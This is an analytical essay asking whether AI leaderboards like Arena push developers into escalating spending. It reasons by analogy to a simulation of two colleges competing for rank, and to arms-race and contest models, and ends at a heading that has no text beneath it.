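# Do public leaderboards push AI developers into escalating spending? A feedback-loop analysis drawn from college tuition

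## What do a college ranking and an AI leaderboard have in common?

A college ranking is a published list of colleges ordered by estimated quality, and an AI leaderboard is a public table of AI models ordered by score. U.S. News & World Report publishes the best-known American college ranking once a year, while the main AI leaderboards can change from day to day as developers release new models. Both have only one first place, and many organizations want it.

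Competing for a high rank can be expensive. In *Tuition too high?*, Pavlov and Katsamakas (2024) built a computer model of two colleges that compete for a ranking. Spending, debt and tuition rose in every scenario they ran except the one in which a college stopped paying attention to its rank. AI developers, meaning the companies and laboratories that build AI models, also compete in public view, and they spend very large amounts of money, computing power and staff time. Leaderboards may not be the cause, since developers have plenty of other reasons to buy chips. The tuition study covers only colleges and does not discuss AI, so anything it suggests about developers is an inference, and a link between ranking and spending that holds for colleges may not hold for them.

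### Why outsiders rely on rankings

The quality of a college is hard for applicants to judge before they enroll. Much of what matters, such as what the degree will be worth in ten years, becomes clear only long after they have paid, and most people choose a college only once. Pavlov and Katsamakas, drawing on earlier research, argue that outsiders rely on rankings because educational quality is hard to determine objectively and a ranking at least looks scientific. Employers, donors and funding agencies consult rankings too.

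AI models pose a milder version of the problem, because anyone can try a chatbot for a few minutes, which isn't possible with a degree. But a few minutes of chat show little about how a model handles a week of accounting work, and there are hundreds of models to try. A buyer or investor who doesn't want to test them can look at a leaderboard instead.

### How a college ranking works

Most college rankings are weighted averages. The publisher picks indicators, scores every college on each, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. TIME (2026), for example, bases 75% of a college's total score on student outcomes, 15% on learning environment and 10% on attractiveness, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME’s 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

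The weights are a judgment call, and they can determine which college ranks higher. In an invented example, one college scores 80, 60 and 40 on those three indicators, for a total of 73, and another scores 70, 90 and 90, for a total of 75. If the weights change to 85%, 10% and 5%, the first college gets 76 and the second 73, so their order reverses even though neither college has changed.

The California Institute of Technology rose from ninth in the U.S. News ranking in 1998 to first in 1999 because the magazine changed its method. Pavlov and Katsamakas take this example from earlier work by Monks and Ehrenberg. In September 2026, MIT took first place from Princeton, which had held it for 15 years, after U.S. News added a factor for earnings by major (*Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking after 15 years*, The Daily Princetonian, 2026).

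A college can gain points in the U.S. News ranking by spending more, whether or not its students learn more. UCLA Alumni's *UCLA's no. 2 public school ranking* lists the weights for the 2026 edition. Spending per student on academic programs and services counts for 8% and faculty salaries for 6%, compared with 21% for graduation rates and 20% for a survey of other colleges' leaders.

### Two kinds of AI leaderboard

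The first kind collects people's preferences. The main example is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. According to LMArena, it began in 2023 as a project of the research group LMSYS and later became a company. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote does not count if the voter already knows the names. Developers also use the site to test unreleased models under codenames. Arena makes money by selling evaluations, including to developers whose models it ranks.

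Arena turns votes into a ranking by fitting the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each AI model one number for its strength. Arena chooses the numbers that make the observed votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. It originally used Elo, the chess system that updates a player's rating after each game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that Arena switched because most AI models stay the same after release, so the order of the votes shouldn't matter, and because Bradley–Terry gave steadier ratings.

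The ratings keep the chess scale, which makes it possible to turn a gap into a probability. If model A's rating exceeds model B's by *d* points, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and more than 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and its Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. With *d* = 7, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.96), or about 0.51, so the first model should beat the second in about 51 contests out of 100. Against the tenth-placed model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with 1,501 points, it should still win only about 54. Such small differences in quality could have large consequences if users and investors respond to a model's rank, but should have almost none if they respond to the gap in points.

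The second kind of leaderboard is the composite index, which averages a model's results on many tests into one score. It resembles a college ranking more closely. The company Artificial Analysis runs a prominent one. Version 5.0.1, described in the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, uses nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general. The average of these, about 26, determines its rank.

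Composite AI indexes change their methods much faster than college rankings do. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, its index was at version 4.3 in early September 2026 and had ten tests. By November, three of those tests had been removed, two new ones had been added, and several of the rest had been updated to new versions. New competitors also arrive often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records additions to its various boards on both September 28 and 29. A developer that loses its place may therefore have only days to respond, while a college has a year.

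The leaderboards also put different developers first. Epoch AI's *Models*, a database from a research group that tracks AI, ranks an OpenAI model from September 2026 first on its capabilities index. No Google model is in the top ten, but none of those ten is newer than September, and Google's current leaders on Arena may be missing. A developer that trails on one leaderboard can advertise its rank on another.

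### Stocks, flows, delays and loops

Pavlov and Katsamakas use system dynamics, a method that models a system as stocks, flows, delays and feedback loops, then simulates it over time. The method originated at MIT in the late 1950s. Its central idea is that the connections between a system's parts explain much of its behavior.

A *stock* is an amount that accumulates, such as the water in a bathtub. A *flow* is the rate at which a stock fills or empties, such as how fast water runs from the tap. A college's buildings and debt are stocks, and its construction and borrowing are flows.

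A *delay* is the time between an action and its effect. Someone in a cold shower turns the handle, feels no change, turns it further and then gets scalded. The delay is longer for new buildings, which take three years in the tuition model.

A *reinforcing loop* is a cycle of cause and effect that amplifies an initial change. Compound interest is the usual example, since interest adds to savings, which then earn more interest. The tuition model has two reinforcing loops. In R1, a college with a better reputation attracts more resources and uses them to get better results, which improve its reputation further. In R2, the same loop works in reverse at a rival college, where a worse reputation brings in fewer resources, which lead to worse results and damage its reputation further.

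A *balancing loop* is a circle of causes that works to close a gap. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than the set temperature and off when the room reaches it. The tuition model also has two balancing loops. In B2, the trailing college tries to catch up, and in B1, the leading college tries to restore its lead when that lead shrinks.

A single balancing loop is usually harmless, but two loops escalate when each takes its target from the other. For example, if two groups at neighboring restaurant tables each talk just loudly enough to hear themselves over the other, both keep getting louder, even though nobody wants a loud restaurant.

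Suppose two colleges each have 100 square feet of building space per student, and each wants 5% more than the other. The first expands to 105. The second now wants 5% more than 105, so it expands to 110.25, and the first needs about 115.8 to regain its lead. After fifteen such moves, the college that expanded last has about 208 square feet per student, more than twice what it started with, but its lead is still 5%. Each college is in a balancing loop, because it expands only to close the gap between the space it has and the space it wants. But closing one college's gap opens a gap for the other, so the two balancing loops together form a reinforcing loop.

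The escalation depends mainly on two conditions. First, the colleges' targets have to be incompatible. If each college were content to match the other, neither would build anything, because both start at 100. Second, each college has to respond to what the other has. This second condition is the one to check in AI, because two developers might both double their spending just to meet customer demand, with neither caring what the other does. Rising spending alone is therefore not enough to show a race. Evidence of a race would be a developer spending more because a rival had pulled ahead.

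Colleges that behave this way are in *positional competition*, where what counts is standing relative to rivals, so one competitor's gain is another's loss. Similarly, when everyone at a concert stands up to see better, no one gets a better view and everyone is less comfortable. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers and colleges, because their competition can be only partly wasteful. It can also leave users with better models and students with nicer buildings.

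### How the two cases line up

The table sets the parts of the tuition model beside their nearest counterparts in AI. The pairings, like the doubts about them, are inferences.

| Tuition model | AI counterpart | Where the fit is already doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| College | Developer | The model has two colleges; AI has many developers |
| Applicants | Users or investors | The model fixes the number of applicants; the number of AI users is growing, and a user can try several models |
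| Facilities | Compute (computing power) | The ranking counts facilities directly; leaderboards generally do not count compute |
| Tuition | Price or outside funding | Developers do not cover deficits chiefly by raising prices |

The parallel in the last row is the weakest. In the tuition model, a college that runs a deficit raises its tuition, so students pay for the competition. An AI developer that runs a deficit usually turns to investors, lenders or a profitable parent company. Prices also don't track leaderboard rank. In Arena's November table, the first-placed model costs $8 per million tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill), the sixth $40, the eighth $32 and the eleventh $3. In an AI version of the tuition model, whoever supplies the capital would therefore pay first, and users might pay later or never.

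The facilities row has a subtler problem, which is that neither AI leaderboard gives credit for what a developer spent. The ranking agency in the tuition model rewards spending per student and building space, and the actual U.S. News formula, as noted, also gives some credit for spending. Artificial Analysis publishes the cost of running each model on its tests, but that is a cost to the user and doesn't count toward the score. Arena's voters see two answers but not the developers' budgets. Money can therefore raise a model's place only through better answers or higher test results. How reliably spending improves either is an empirical question that doesn't arise in the tuition model.

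## How does the tuition model turn a ranking into rising spending?

In Pavlov and Katsamakas's model, a ranking agency puts one of two colleges first, and two thirds of all applicants apply there. The other college constructs buildings to overtake it, the former leader builds to regain first place, and both borrow to pay for the construction. Running costs and debt payments grow until the colleges run deficits and raise tuition.

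The two colleges are nearly identical. Each is a private nonprofit that depends on tuition, does no research, and has 3,375 students, with 750 arriving each year. They compete by adding classrooms, teaching laboratories and dorm rooms, and they also adjust financial aid. Neither can win applicants by hiring better professors or shrinking its classes, so any race between them has to be over buildings.

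The colleges in the two-college model are based on the single college that Pavlov and Katsamakas (2020) simulated in *Will colleges survive the storm of declining enrollments?*, which had the same enrollment. They adapted their model from one that researchers had developed in consultation with a private university. Tuition was fixed at $60,000 in their model, so the college could run out of money but could not raise its price. In the two-college model, tuition starts at $31,187 and can rise.

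### Two loops widen a lead and two close it

R1 is the loop in which College A's reputation reinforces itself. Its reputation attracts strong applicants, professors and donations, which College A uses to produce results that people notice, such as publications and press coverage. In *Thinking in Systems*, Donella Meadows describes a neighborhood contest with a $100 prize for the best Christmas lights. The family that won the first year spent the money on more lights, and the contest ended after they had won three years in a row.

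R2 is the same loop in reverse at College B. As College A's reputation rises, College B finds it harder to recruit students, hire professors and raise money. Its weaker results increase College A's advantage even if College A does nothing more. R1 and R2 together are usually called "success to the successful." Kim adds in *System Archetypes at a Glance* that the loser may have been the better choice, because the winner's early success justifies giving it resources that the loser needed to prove itself.

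College B responds by starting a project that improves its reputation (B2). College A has no reason to respond (B1) while its lead is large, but it has to act once the lead starts to disappear. Winston (2000) similarly argued in *The Positional Arms Race in Higher Education* that, among real colleges, competition from a school lower in the hierarchy forces a response more effectively than competition from above.

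R1 and R2 widen the gap between the colleges, while B1 and B2 narrow it. If R1 and R2 were much stronger, College A would pull away and have no further need to spend. The race becomes expensive only if the colleges keep overtaking each other. Whether they do depends on the numerical strengths of these loops, which the diagram doesn't show.

### A tiny lead is worth 6,667 applicants

The ranking agency gives College A a score, or index:

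I(A) = *w*₁ · Q(A)/[Q(A) + Q(B)] + *w*₂ · e(A)/[e(A) + e(B)] + *w*₃ · s(A)/[s(A) + s(B)]

Here Q is reputation, e is spending per student, s is student building space per student, and *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the weights. Each fraction is College A's share of the two colleges' total. If the weights add up to one, two colleges that match on everything score 0.5 each.

Pavlov and Katsamakas don't publish the weights, so suppose each is one third. College A has a reputation of 0.62 and College B has 0.60. They spend the same amount per student, but A has 100 square feet of space per student and B has 105.

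- College A scores (0.5082 + 0.5 + 0.4878)/3 = 0.4987.
- College B scores (0.4918 + 0.5 + 0.5122)/3 = 0.5013.

College B ranks first despite its worse reputation. It didn't need all of the extra space, since anything above 103.4 square feet would have been enough.

The agency then discards the scores and tells applicants only who came first. There are 20,000 applicants a year, and they divide according to this rule:

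Applications to A = 20,000 × (1 − Rank(A)/[Rank(A) + Rank(B)])

The college in first place gets two-thirds of the pool, or about 13,333 applications, and the other gets about 6,667. A gap of 0.0027 in the index therefore gives the leader twice as many applications as its rival, and a gap a hundred times larger would have the same effect. In this extreme case, people respond only to rank and not to score, so the last few square feet a college needs to overtake its rival are far more valuable than any others.

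Each college aims for 750 new students a year wherever it ranks, so when first place brings the leader more applicants, it rejects more of them. If 30% of admitted students enroll, each college has to admit 2,500 people, which is 19% of applicants for the leader and 38% for the second-place college. In the model, selectivity is the average of the rejection rate and the share of admitted students who enroll, and reputation is the average of selectivity and student satisfaction. If students at the two colleges are equally satisfied, R1 gives the leader about 0.047 points more reputation than the second-place college.

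That is more than twice the lead of 0.02 in the worked example. With reputations near 0.6, equal weights and equal spending, 5% more space would no longer be enough for the trailing college to overtake the leader. In the simulations it does overtake, so either the weights favor buildings and spending, or the trailing college spends more per student.

Financial aid may account for part of the rise. A college that expects too few applications raises its aid per student in proportion to the shortfall. If it needs 10,000 applications and expects 6,667, it offers 1.5 times its usual aid. Since Pavlov and Katsamakas count aid as a college expenditure, the extra aid should also raise the college's score for spending per student. A college that has to discount tuition to fill its classes would then climb the ranking partly because of those discounts.

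New buildings can also help in two ways, because they add to space per student and their running costs add to spending per student. Meadows warns in *Thinking in Systems* that measuring education by the money spent per student "will ensure money spent per student." She leaves open whether the education gets any better. In the tuition model it improves little, if at all, because student satisfaction depends on teaching loads and the faculty's working conditions, and student space affects neither.

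### Five percent more than the neighbor

Each college decides how much to build with a matching rule:

New space wanted = (1 + *k*) × rival's space per student × own students − own finished and planned space

If the answer is negative, the college wants nothing new. The competitive edge, *k*, is 0.05 in most scenarios, so each college aims for 5% more space per student than its rival. If both have 100 square feet per student, a college with 3,375 students has 337,500 square feet and wants another 16,875. It approves only half the projects it wants, and approved space takes three years on average to build.

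*Thinking in Systems* calls this kind of decision rule "I'll raise you one." The rule can lead a college to build but never to close anything. The equations also omit demolition and wear, so student space can only grow. Ten alternate moves of 5% raise space per student by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), or from 100 square feet to 163. Pavlov and Katsamakas estimate that running a building costs $159 per square foot per year, so the extra 63 square feet cost about $10,000 per student a year, before interest on the loans.

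The matching rule does not use rank. A college that follows it bases its building decisions on its rival's buildings, and would make the same decisions whether it ranked first or second, or if applicants ignored the ranking and split evenly. The extra applicants affect a college's reputation and finances, but in the published equations they have no direct effect on how much it builds. The simulation may differ a little from the equations. In Pavlov and Katsamakas's account, College A starts building as soon as it loses first place, whereas under the matching rule alone it would have started at about the same time as College B.

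The model contains two separate claims, and the simulations don't derive one from the other. The first is that a higher rank brings rewards, and the second is that competitors respond to each other by spending. Proof that topping a leaderboard brings AI developers a large reward would therefore not show that they spend more when a rival moves ahead.

The matching rule also leaves out cost, so a college never considers whether another 5% is worth the money. In Lewis Richardson's older model of arms races, cost can stop the escalation. Each country's armaments grow in proportion to the other's and shrink in proportion to its own, because armaments are expensive to maintain. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) interprets the growth coefficients as mutual fear and the shrinkage coefficients as economic self-restraint.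 If neither country is slow to react, the race settles down when the product of the two restraint coefficients is greater than the product of the two fear coefficients.

Neither paper applies this test to colleges. If we ignore approvals and delays and assume that each college closes its gap at some speed *r*, its space per student changes by *r* × (1.05 × rival's space − own space). The restraint coefficient is therefore *r*, and the fear coefficient is 1.05*r*. The race never settles because the product of the two colleges' restraint coefficients, *r*², is smaller than the product of their fear coefficients, 1.1025*r*².

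A little cost restraint would stop the escalation. If concern about costs led each college to trim its target by 5%, each would want 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975 times its rival's space, and two equal colleges would build nothing. The escalation depends on colleges insisting on being at least slightly ahead, whatever the cost.

Faria and Martynyuk also prove that slow reactions can destabilize a race that restraint would otherwise contain. For two identical countries with a restraint coefficient of 1 per year and a fear coefficient of 0.5, their formula gives a longest safe delay of about 1.05 years. The three-year building delay in the tuition model is less dangerous than this suggests. Each college counts the space it has already planned, so it does not order the same building twice, and the delay postpones the costs instead.

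### The bill arrives late

Pavlov and Katsamakas assume that colleges build with borrowed money. Every new building adds to a college's debt, and the college then has to repay the loan, pay interest on it and run the building. It also has to pay for faculty salaries and financial aid. It covers all these costs with tuition, withdrawals from the endowment and any cash saved from earlier surpluses. In the model, gifts for running costs are zero.

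When costs exceed revenue, the college raises tuition:

Tuition increase in a year = the smaller of (deficit ÷ students) and (5% of current tuition)

The deficit here has to be a positive number. The printed equation uses net revenue, which is negative in a deficit, so taken literally it would cut tuition when a college loses money. The surrounding text makes clear that Pavlov and Katsamakas mean the size of the deficit.

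Suppose a college with no spare cash has added 5 square feet per student, and the new space costs $795 per student per year to run. The college can pass on the whole amount at once because it is below the 5% cap, which is $1,559 at the starting tuition. If the deficit were $3,000 per student, tuition would rise by $1,559 in the first year and the college would have to cover the rest another way, such as by borrowing. A college that hit the cap every year would double its tuition in a little over 14 years.

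Any surplus goes into the cash reserve, which can delay the next tuition increase but doesn't lower tuition. Tuition, like building space, can therefore rise but not fall. Winston described the same pattern in real higher education, where costs rise as colleges try to improve their position but prices don't fall.

The Pavlov and Katsamakas model of a single college shows how an expansion can look successful after two years but leave the college in deficit after ten. In one set of runs, applications fall by 5%, too little to reduce enrollment, and a college that does nothing breaks even for ten years. In another run, the college expands classroom space by 10% per student and, on an optimistic assumption, enrolls 20% more new students each year as a result. It has a surplus of $4.9 million after two years, but a deficit of $1.1 million and a debt of $64 million after ten.

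That college at least got more students to share the costs. In the two-college model, the target stays at 750 students a year, so the same number of students has to pay for more and more space. A college that ranks higher can spend less on financial aid, but only until its rival overtakes it.

### What happened in the simulations

Pavlov and Katsamakas ran five scenarios. In four of them (S1, S3, S4 and S5), both colleges keep competing for the ranking. In S2, one college stops competing, and tuition stops growing.

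S1 is the basic case. The colleges start in a steady state without a ranking, and small differences in their starting values give College A a slightly better reputation. The ranking appears in Year 5 with College A in first place, and College A's applications surge. College B builds and takes first place by Year 9. College A builds in response, and the two keep trading places. Over the whole run, College A is first 52% of the time and College B 48%.

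The even split shows that B1 and B2 are stronger than R1 and R2. One reason is that the second-place college never runs short of applicants. It still gets about 6,667 applications for 750 places, so losing makes it somewhat less selective and leaves it with less money for aid, but it can fill its classes and borrow for the next building. In a market where falling behind meant losing customers, R2 might end the race by eliminating a competitor.

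Tuition barely changes at first because the colleges run surpluses and don't need to raise it until about Year 20, some 15 years after the ranking appeared. After that, it escalates. An observer who compared tuition in Years 4 and 15 would have concluded that the ranking was harmless, although the colleges had been adding buildings for years.

The other three scenarios give College B some kind of help.

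| Scenario | What changes | College B in first place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The ranking begins in Year 5 | 48% of the time | Tuition rises after about Year 20 |
| S3 | College B also gets a large gift for construction in Year 20 | Not published | Tuition still rises; College B borrows less |
| S4 | College B aims for 20% more space than its rival from Year 25 | 53% | Tuition and debt rise |
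| S5 | College B gets the gift and also aims for 20% more | 58% | Tuition rises fastest; average debt and spending per student are the highest |

In S3, the gift pays for some of College B's construction and leaves it in a stronger financial position than College A. But each college still wants 5% more than the other, so the race continues.

In S4, College B becomes far more aggressive for a fairly small gain. Two moves in a row, one by each college, used to multiply space by 1.05 × 1.05, or about 1.10. With College B aiming for 20%, they multiply it by 1.05 × 1.20 = 1.26. On that simple arithmetic, ten alternating moves would more than triple the space per student, compared with the earlier increase of 63%. Construction delays and rejected projects slow this growth in the simulation. College B's share of time in first place rises from 48% to 53%, which somewhat understates the effect because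 the percentages cover the whole run and College B's policy changes only in Year 25.

S5 is the best scenario for College B, which leads 58% of the time, takes on less debt, and charges less than College A in nearly every year after Year 25. It is the worst scenario for the two colleges combined, with the highest average debt of any scenario even though College B has a gift to build with. This suggests that College A is carrying much of the extra borrowing. A donor who wanted to make college more affordable would have made it less affordable on average, because College A had to respond to College B's donated buildings without a gift of its own.

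In *A Feedback Explanation of Tuition Inflation*, a conference version of the study, Pavlov and Katsamakas called this kind of outcome a "competition trap." Each college responds sensibly to what the other is doing, but both end up with higher costs and roughly the same positions they started with.

### Which results come from the assumptions

The growth in buildings follows from the matching rule, so finding it didn't require a simulation. The rule might describe well how college presidents behave, but the simulation can't show that it does, because Pavlov and Katsamakas built the rule into the model.

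Several other assumptions help to keep the race going:

- The index rewards spending directly. A college can improve its score by becoming more expensive, even if nothing else about it changes.
- The pool stays at 20,000 applicants a year. Higher tuition at both colleges doesn't lead anyone to skip college or go somewhere cheaper.
- Students can borrow without limit, so they can always pay the higher price.

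Price affects only a student's decision to accept an offer, which depends on tuition after aid relative to what the college has charged in recent years. Once students are used to a higher price, it no longer affects their decision. (The printed formula has another sign problem, since with the published value of −0.3 a discount would make students less likely to enroll.) According to *Thinking in Systems*, escalation usually ends when one or both competitors break down. In the tuition model, a steady supply of students who can borrow whatever they need removes the most obvious way for a college to break down.

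The model also leaves out other explanations for rising tuition. The best known is Baumol's "cost disease," in which colleges have to raise salaries to compete with industries that are becoming more productive, even though a professor can't teach many more students than before without lowering quality. The simulation keeps the average salary at $50,000 to
 isolate the effect of the building race, so it can't show how much of the actual rise in tuition is due to competition among colleges and how much to salaries.

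The numbers are mostly assumed or borrowed from earlier models, and Pavlov and Katsamakas did not fit the two-college model to the history of any real college. They wrote that the results of their 2020 simulations "do not provide precise forecasts for any given college," and the same caution applies here. The published values are also not quite consistent. With 675 professors at $50,000 each and about 550,000 square feet of buildings at $159 per square foot, a college would spend roughly $35,900 per student before any financial aid. Starting tuition is $31,187, and the largest permitted withdrawal from the endowment adds only about $740. Such a college would start with a deficit, but the colleges in S1 start with surpluses, so at least one published value must differ from what the simulation used. The appendix also omits the ranking weights, the interest rate on debt and the cost of construction,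 so nobody could reproduce the 52% or Year 20 results from the paper alone.

Those exact figures therefore deserve little weight. The order of events is more believable because it depends less on particular values. In the model, the colleges build first, debt accumulates while the budget still looks healthy, and tuition rises last. The result about gifts is also fairly robust. As long as both colleges follow the matching rule and can find the money, there is no reason to expect a gift to one of them to slow the race.

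*Why is college tuition rising?* also simulates two competing universities and similarly finds that they drift toward higher tuition in order to survive and grow. This is only modest support, since it uses the same method and another simplified pair of universities. Together, the two models can show that competition is capable of raising tuition, but determining whether it has done so requires evidence from real colleges.

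## Why does tuition stop rising when one college ignores the ranking, and would it with three?

Tuition stops growing in only one of the five scenarios that Pavlov and Katsamakas ran. In that scenario, S2, College B starts ignoring the ranking in Year 25 and no longer tries to keep up with College A's buildings. College B drops to second place and stays there, and the share of applicants it admits rises from less than 20% to nearly 40%. College A ranks first 67% of the time, counting the years before College B quit.

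When comparing the scenarios, Pavlov and Katsamakas write that tuition growth "stopped," but in the abstract they write that ignoring the ranking "decreases" tuition, debt and spending per student. For tuition, "stopped" fits better, because tuition never falls in the model. Debt can fall, since a college that has stopped borrowing can pay off its loans. "Decreases" may also mean "leaves lower than in the other scenarios." S2 has the lowest average debt and the lowest average spending per student of the five scenarios.

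### Why one exit is enough with two colleges

Under the matching rule, College A wants 5% more space per student than College B has. That target rises as long as College B keeps building. Once College B stops, the target stays fixed and College A can reach it.

Suppose that in Year 25 College B has 150 square feet per student, College A has 145, and neither has anything under construction. College A wants 157.5, so it builds another 12.5. In the basic scenario, College B would then aim for about 165, and College A would have to build again. In S2, College B does not respond, so College A stops building, and space and running costs level off.

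Tuition takes time to stop rising. College A keeps adding buildings it had already planned, and a college whose deficit exceeds the 5% cap on tuition increases may need several years to catch up with its costs. The timing of the exit also matters because neither college demolishes buildings or cuts tuition, so anything added before the exit remains. College B quits about five years after tuition starts to climb. If it had quit in Year 10, when both colleges still had surpluses, tuition might never have risen much.

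The matching rule doesn't use rank, so a college that ignored its rank but still wanted 5% more space than its neighbor would change nothing.

Building would also stop if College B kept competing but accepted being slightly behind. Suppose it were content with 95% of College A's space, while College A still wanted 105% of College B's. Each pair of moves would multiply the target by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so building would stop. If College B wanted exactly as much space as College A, the target would still grow by 5% with every pair of moves.

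Similarly, in an arms race between two countries, one calm country can make up for an aggressive one because, as noted earlier, the condition for stability compares products. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, 2017) also derives this condition.

### Why one exit may not be enough with three

Pavlov and Katsamakas simulated only two colleges, so any answer for three is an inference from their rule. It also requires an assumption that their simulation didn't need, about which of its two rivals a college compares its facilities with. They say a college wants slightly better facilities than its peers. The most natural reading is that it wants to beat all of them, so it aims for 5% more than the rival with the most.

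Suppose Colleges A, B and C each start with 100 square feet per student and all expand at the same time. After two rounds each has 110.25, and College B quits. Colleges A and C keep expanding because each still has the other to beat. Ten rounds later they have about 180 square feet each, the same as if College B had stayed in. If the colleges moved in turn, losing one of them would slow the race somewhat but not end it.

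The answer changes if each college aims for 5% more than the *average* of its rivals. When College B stops at 100, it holds that average down. Colleges A and C then settle at a level *x* where

*x* = 1.05 × (*x* + 100)/2

This gives *x* ≈ 110.5, so the race ends with the two remaining colleges about 10.5% ahead of College B.

Even on this more favorable assumption, one college quitting restrains the others less as the number of colleges grows. With ten colleges, the other nine stop adding space only when they have 75% more than the one that quit. With 21, they stop at 21 times as much, which no college could afford, and with more than 21 they never stop.

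The first assumption seems closer to what a ranking encourages, at least near the top, because a college needs to do more than beat the average to reach first place. A college in the middle of a long ranking might well compare itself with a typical peer. If AI developers who want first place on a leaderboard also watch the leader, one developer's withdrawal would do little to restrain two others that stayed in. This inference is based on a rule for college buildings, and developers may not follow any such rule.

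It may also matter which college leaves. Winston argued that pressure from a lower-placed college forces a response more effectively than pressure from a higher-placed one. If so, if the lowest of three colleges left, the middle one would be under less pressure and could stop pressing the top one. If the top college left instead, that would relieve the other two much less.

### When costs hold competitors back

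Richardson's model, unlike the matching rule, takes cost into account. For two equal countries, with armaments *x* and *y*, the first country's equation is

d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *y* − *m* · *x* + *g*

As before, *a* measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's armaments, and *m* measures how much cost restrains it. The term *g* is a grievance that would lead the country to arm even against an unarmed rival. The second country has the same equation with *x* and *y* swapped. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think."

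With *N* equal competitors, each reacts to *N* − 1 rivals. If all of them have the same amount *x*, then

d*x*/d*t* = [(*N* − 1) · *a* − *m*] · *x* + *g*

Spending runs away when (*N* − 1) · *a* is greater than *m*, and otherwise settles down. (Beckmann and colleagues write that a race among three equal countries is stable when *m* is greater than *a*, in the notation used here, but their own equations require *m* to be greater than 2*a*.)

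If *m* is 1 per year and *a* is 0.6, each of three competitors has a combined reaction of 1.2 to its two rivals. That is more than *m*, so they race. When one leaves, each remaining competitor's reaction to its one active rival is only 0.6, and the race ends. If the quitter keeps the 100 units of armaments it had, the other two still react to those and, with no grievances, settle at 150 units each rather than falling to zero.

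If *a* is 1.1, the same exit doesn't stop the rise, because the combined reaction falls from 2.2 to 1.1, which is still more than 1. But the exit does slow the rise a good deal, since the long-run growth rate falls from 1.2 per year to 0.1.

So with three competitors, one exit stops the race only if *a* is between half of *m* and *m*. With ten, *a* must be between one ninth and one eighth of *m*, or about 0.111 to 0.125 when *m* is 1. That range is so narrow that one exit probably wouldn't end a race among ten competitors.

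Competitors can also stop reacting to each other while staying in the race. Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, studied this in Richardson's model, treating an alliance as a group of countries that don't react to each other's armaments. A race among many countries is stable if, after suitable weighting, each country's restraint outweighs its reactions to the others. Removing one of these reactions can't make a stable race unstable, and it tends to lower the level at which everyone's armaments settle.

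In the three-way race with *a* = 0.6, a truce between two competitors is enough to make the race stable, even if both still react to the third and it reacts to them. The condition for stability becomes 2*a*² < *m*², which holds because 2 × 0.36 = 0.72 is less than 1. With *a* = 1.1, the left side is 2.42, so the truce is not enough. Šiljak warns that countries outside an alliance may react more strongly to its members, which could cancel the benefit.

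Nobody has measured *a* and *m* for colleges, and the model's record with actual conflicts is poor. Beckmann and colleagues tested it on the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea and found that the data contradicted one of its important predictions. They concluded that the equations were of limited use for modeling how conflicts escalate. The equations are still useful for showing that the effect of one competitor quitting depends on how many remain and how strongly they react.

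### When the prize limits spending

In both models so far, spending can grow forever. Competitors who compare the cost with the reward behave differently. The standard model of such competitors is a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock. As in a raffle, each competitor spends as much as it likes, gets none of it back, and has a chance of winning a prize *V* equal to its share of the total spending.

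If one competitor spends *x* and its rivals spend *S* in total, its expected profit is

*V* · *x*/(*x* + *S*) − *x*

It spends up to the point where one more dollar brings back exactly one dollar in expected winnings, or *V* · *S*/(*x* + *S*)² = 1. When all *N* competitors do the same, *S* = (*N* − 1) · *x*, and each spends

*x* = *V* · (*N* − 1)/*N*²

The table gives the results for a prize of $900.

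| Competitors | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $81 | $810 | $9 |
| 9 | $89 | $800 | $11 |
| 3 | $200 | $600 | $100 |
| 2 | $225 | $450 | $225 |

When one of three competitors leaves, total spending falls from 0.67*V* to 0.50*V*, but the remaining two each spend 12.5% more. If they kept spending the old $200 each, an extra dollar from either would bring in about $1.13, because fewer other tickets are in the raffle. An observer who watched only those two might conclude that the exit had made the race worse. When one of ten competitors leaves, total spending hardly changes.

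If one of the last two competitors leaves, the other can win with a token amount, so spending falls almost to zero. The effect is smaller in S2, where College A keeps all its buildings and only stops adding to them.

Total spending in this contest never reaches the value of the prize, so it can't keep growing unless the prize does. If the prize grows by 10% a year, so does spending, even if no one becomes more aggressive. That would be an important difference for AI, where developers may be spending more because they expect the market to be worth more. In that case, a developer's exit might lower total spending once without changing its growth rate.

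People don't always calculate this carefully. *Challenging the Myth* (Frank, 2004) describes an auction devised by the economist Martin Shubik, in which the highest bidder wins a $20 bill but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their own bid. Most people drop out once the bidding passes $10, but the last two keep going, often to $50. A bidder at $19.50 who quits loses $19.50 for certain, whereas one who bids $20.50 and wins loses only 50 cents. The psychologist Max Bazerman ran almost 200 of these auctions with business students, and the top two bids never added up to less than $39 and once totaled $407.

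These auctions begin with a roomful of bidders, and nearly all of them quit without stopping the escalation. It stops only when one of the last two gives up. The size of the prize still matters, since according to Frank the bidders' losses are roughly proportional to the value of the bill, but the prize doesn't cap spending as it does in a Tullock contest.

Frank also expects competitors to overestimate their chances. He cites a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Leaders with similar overconfidence may be slow to decide that their own organization should leave the competition.

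### Who pays for the exit

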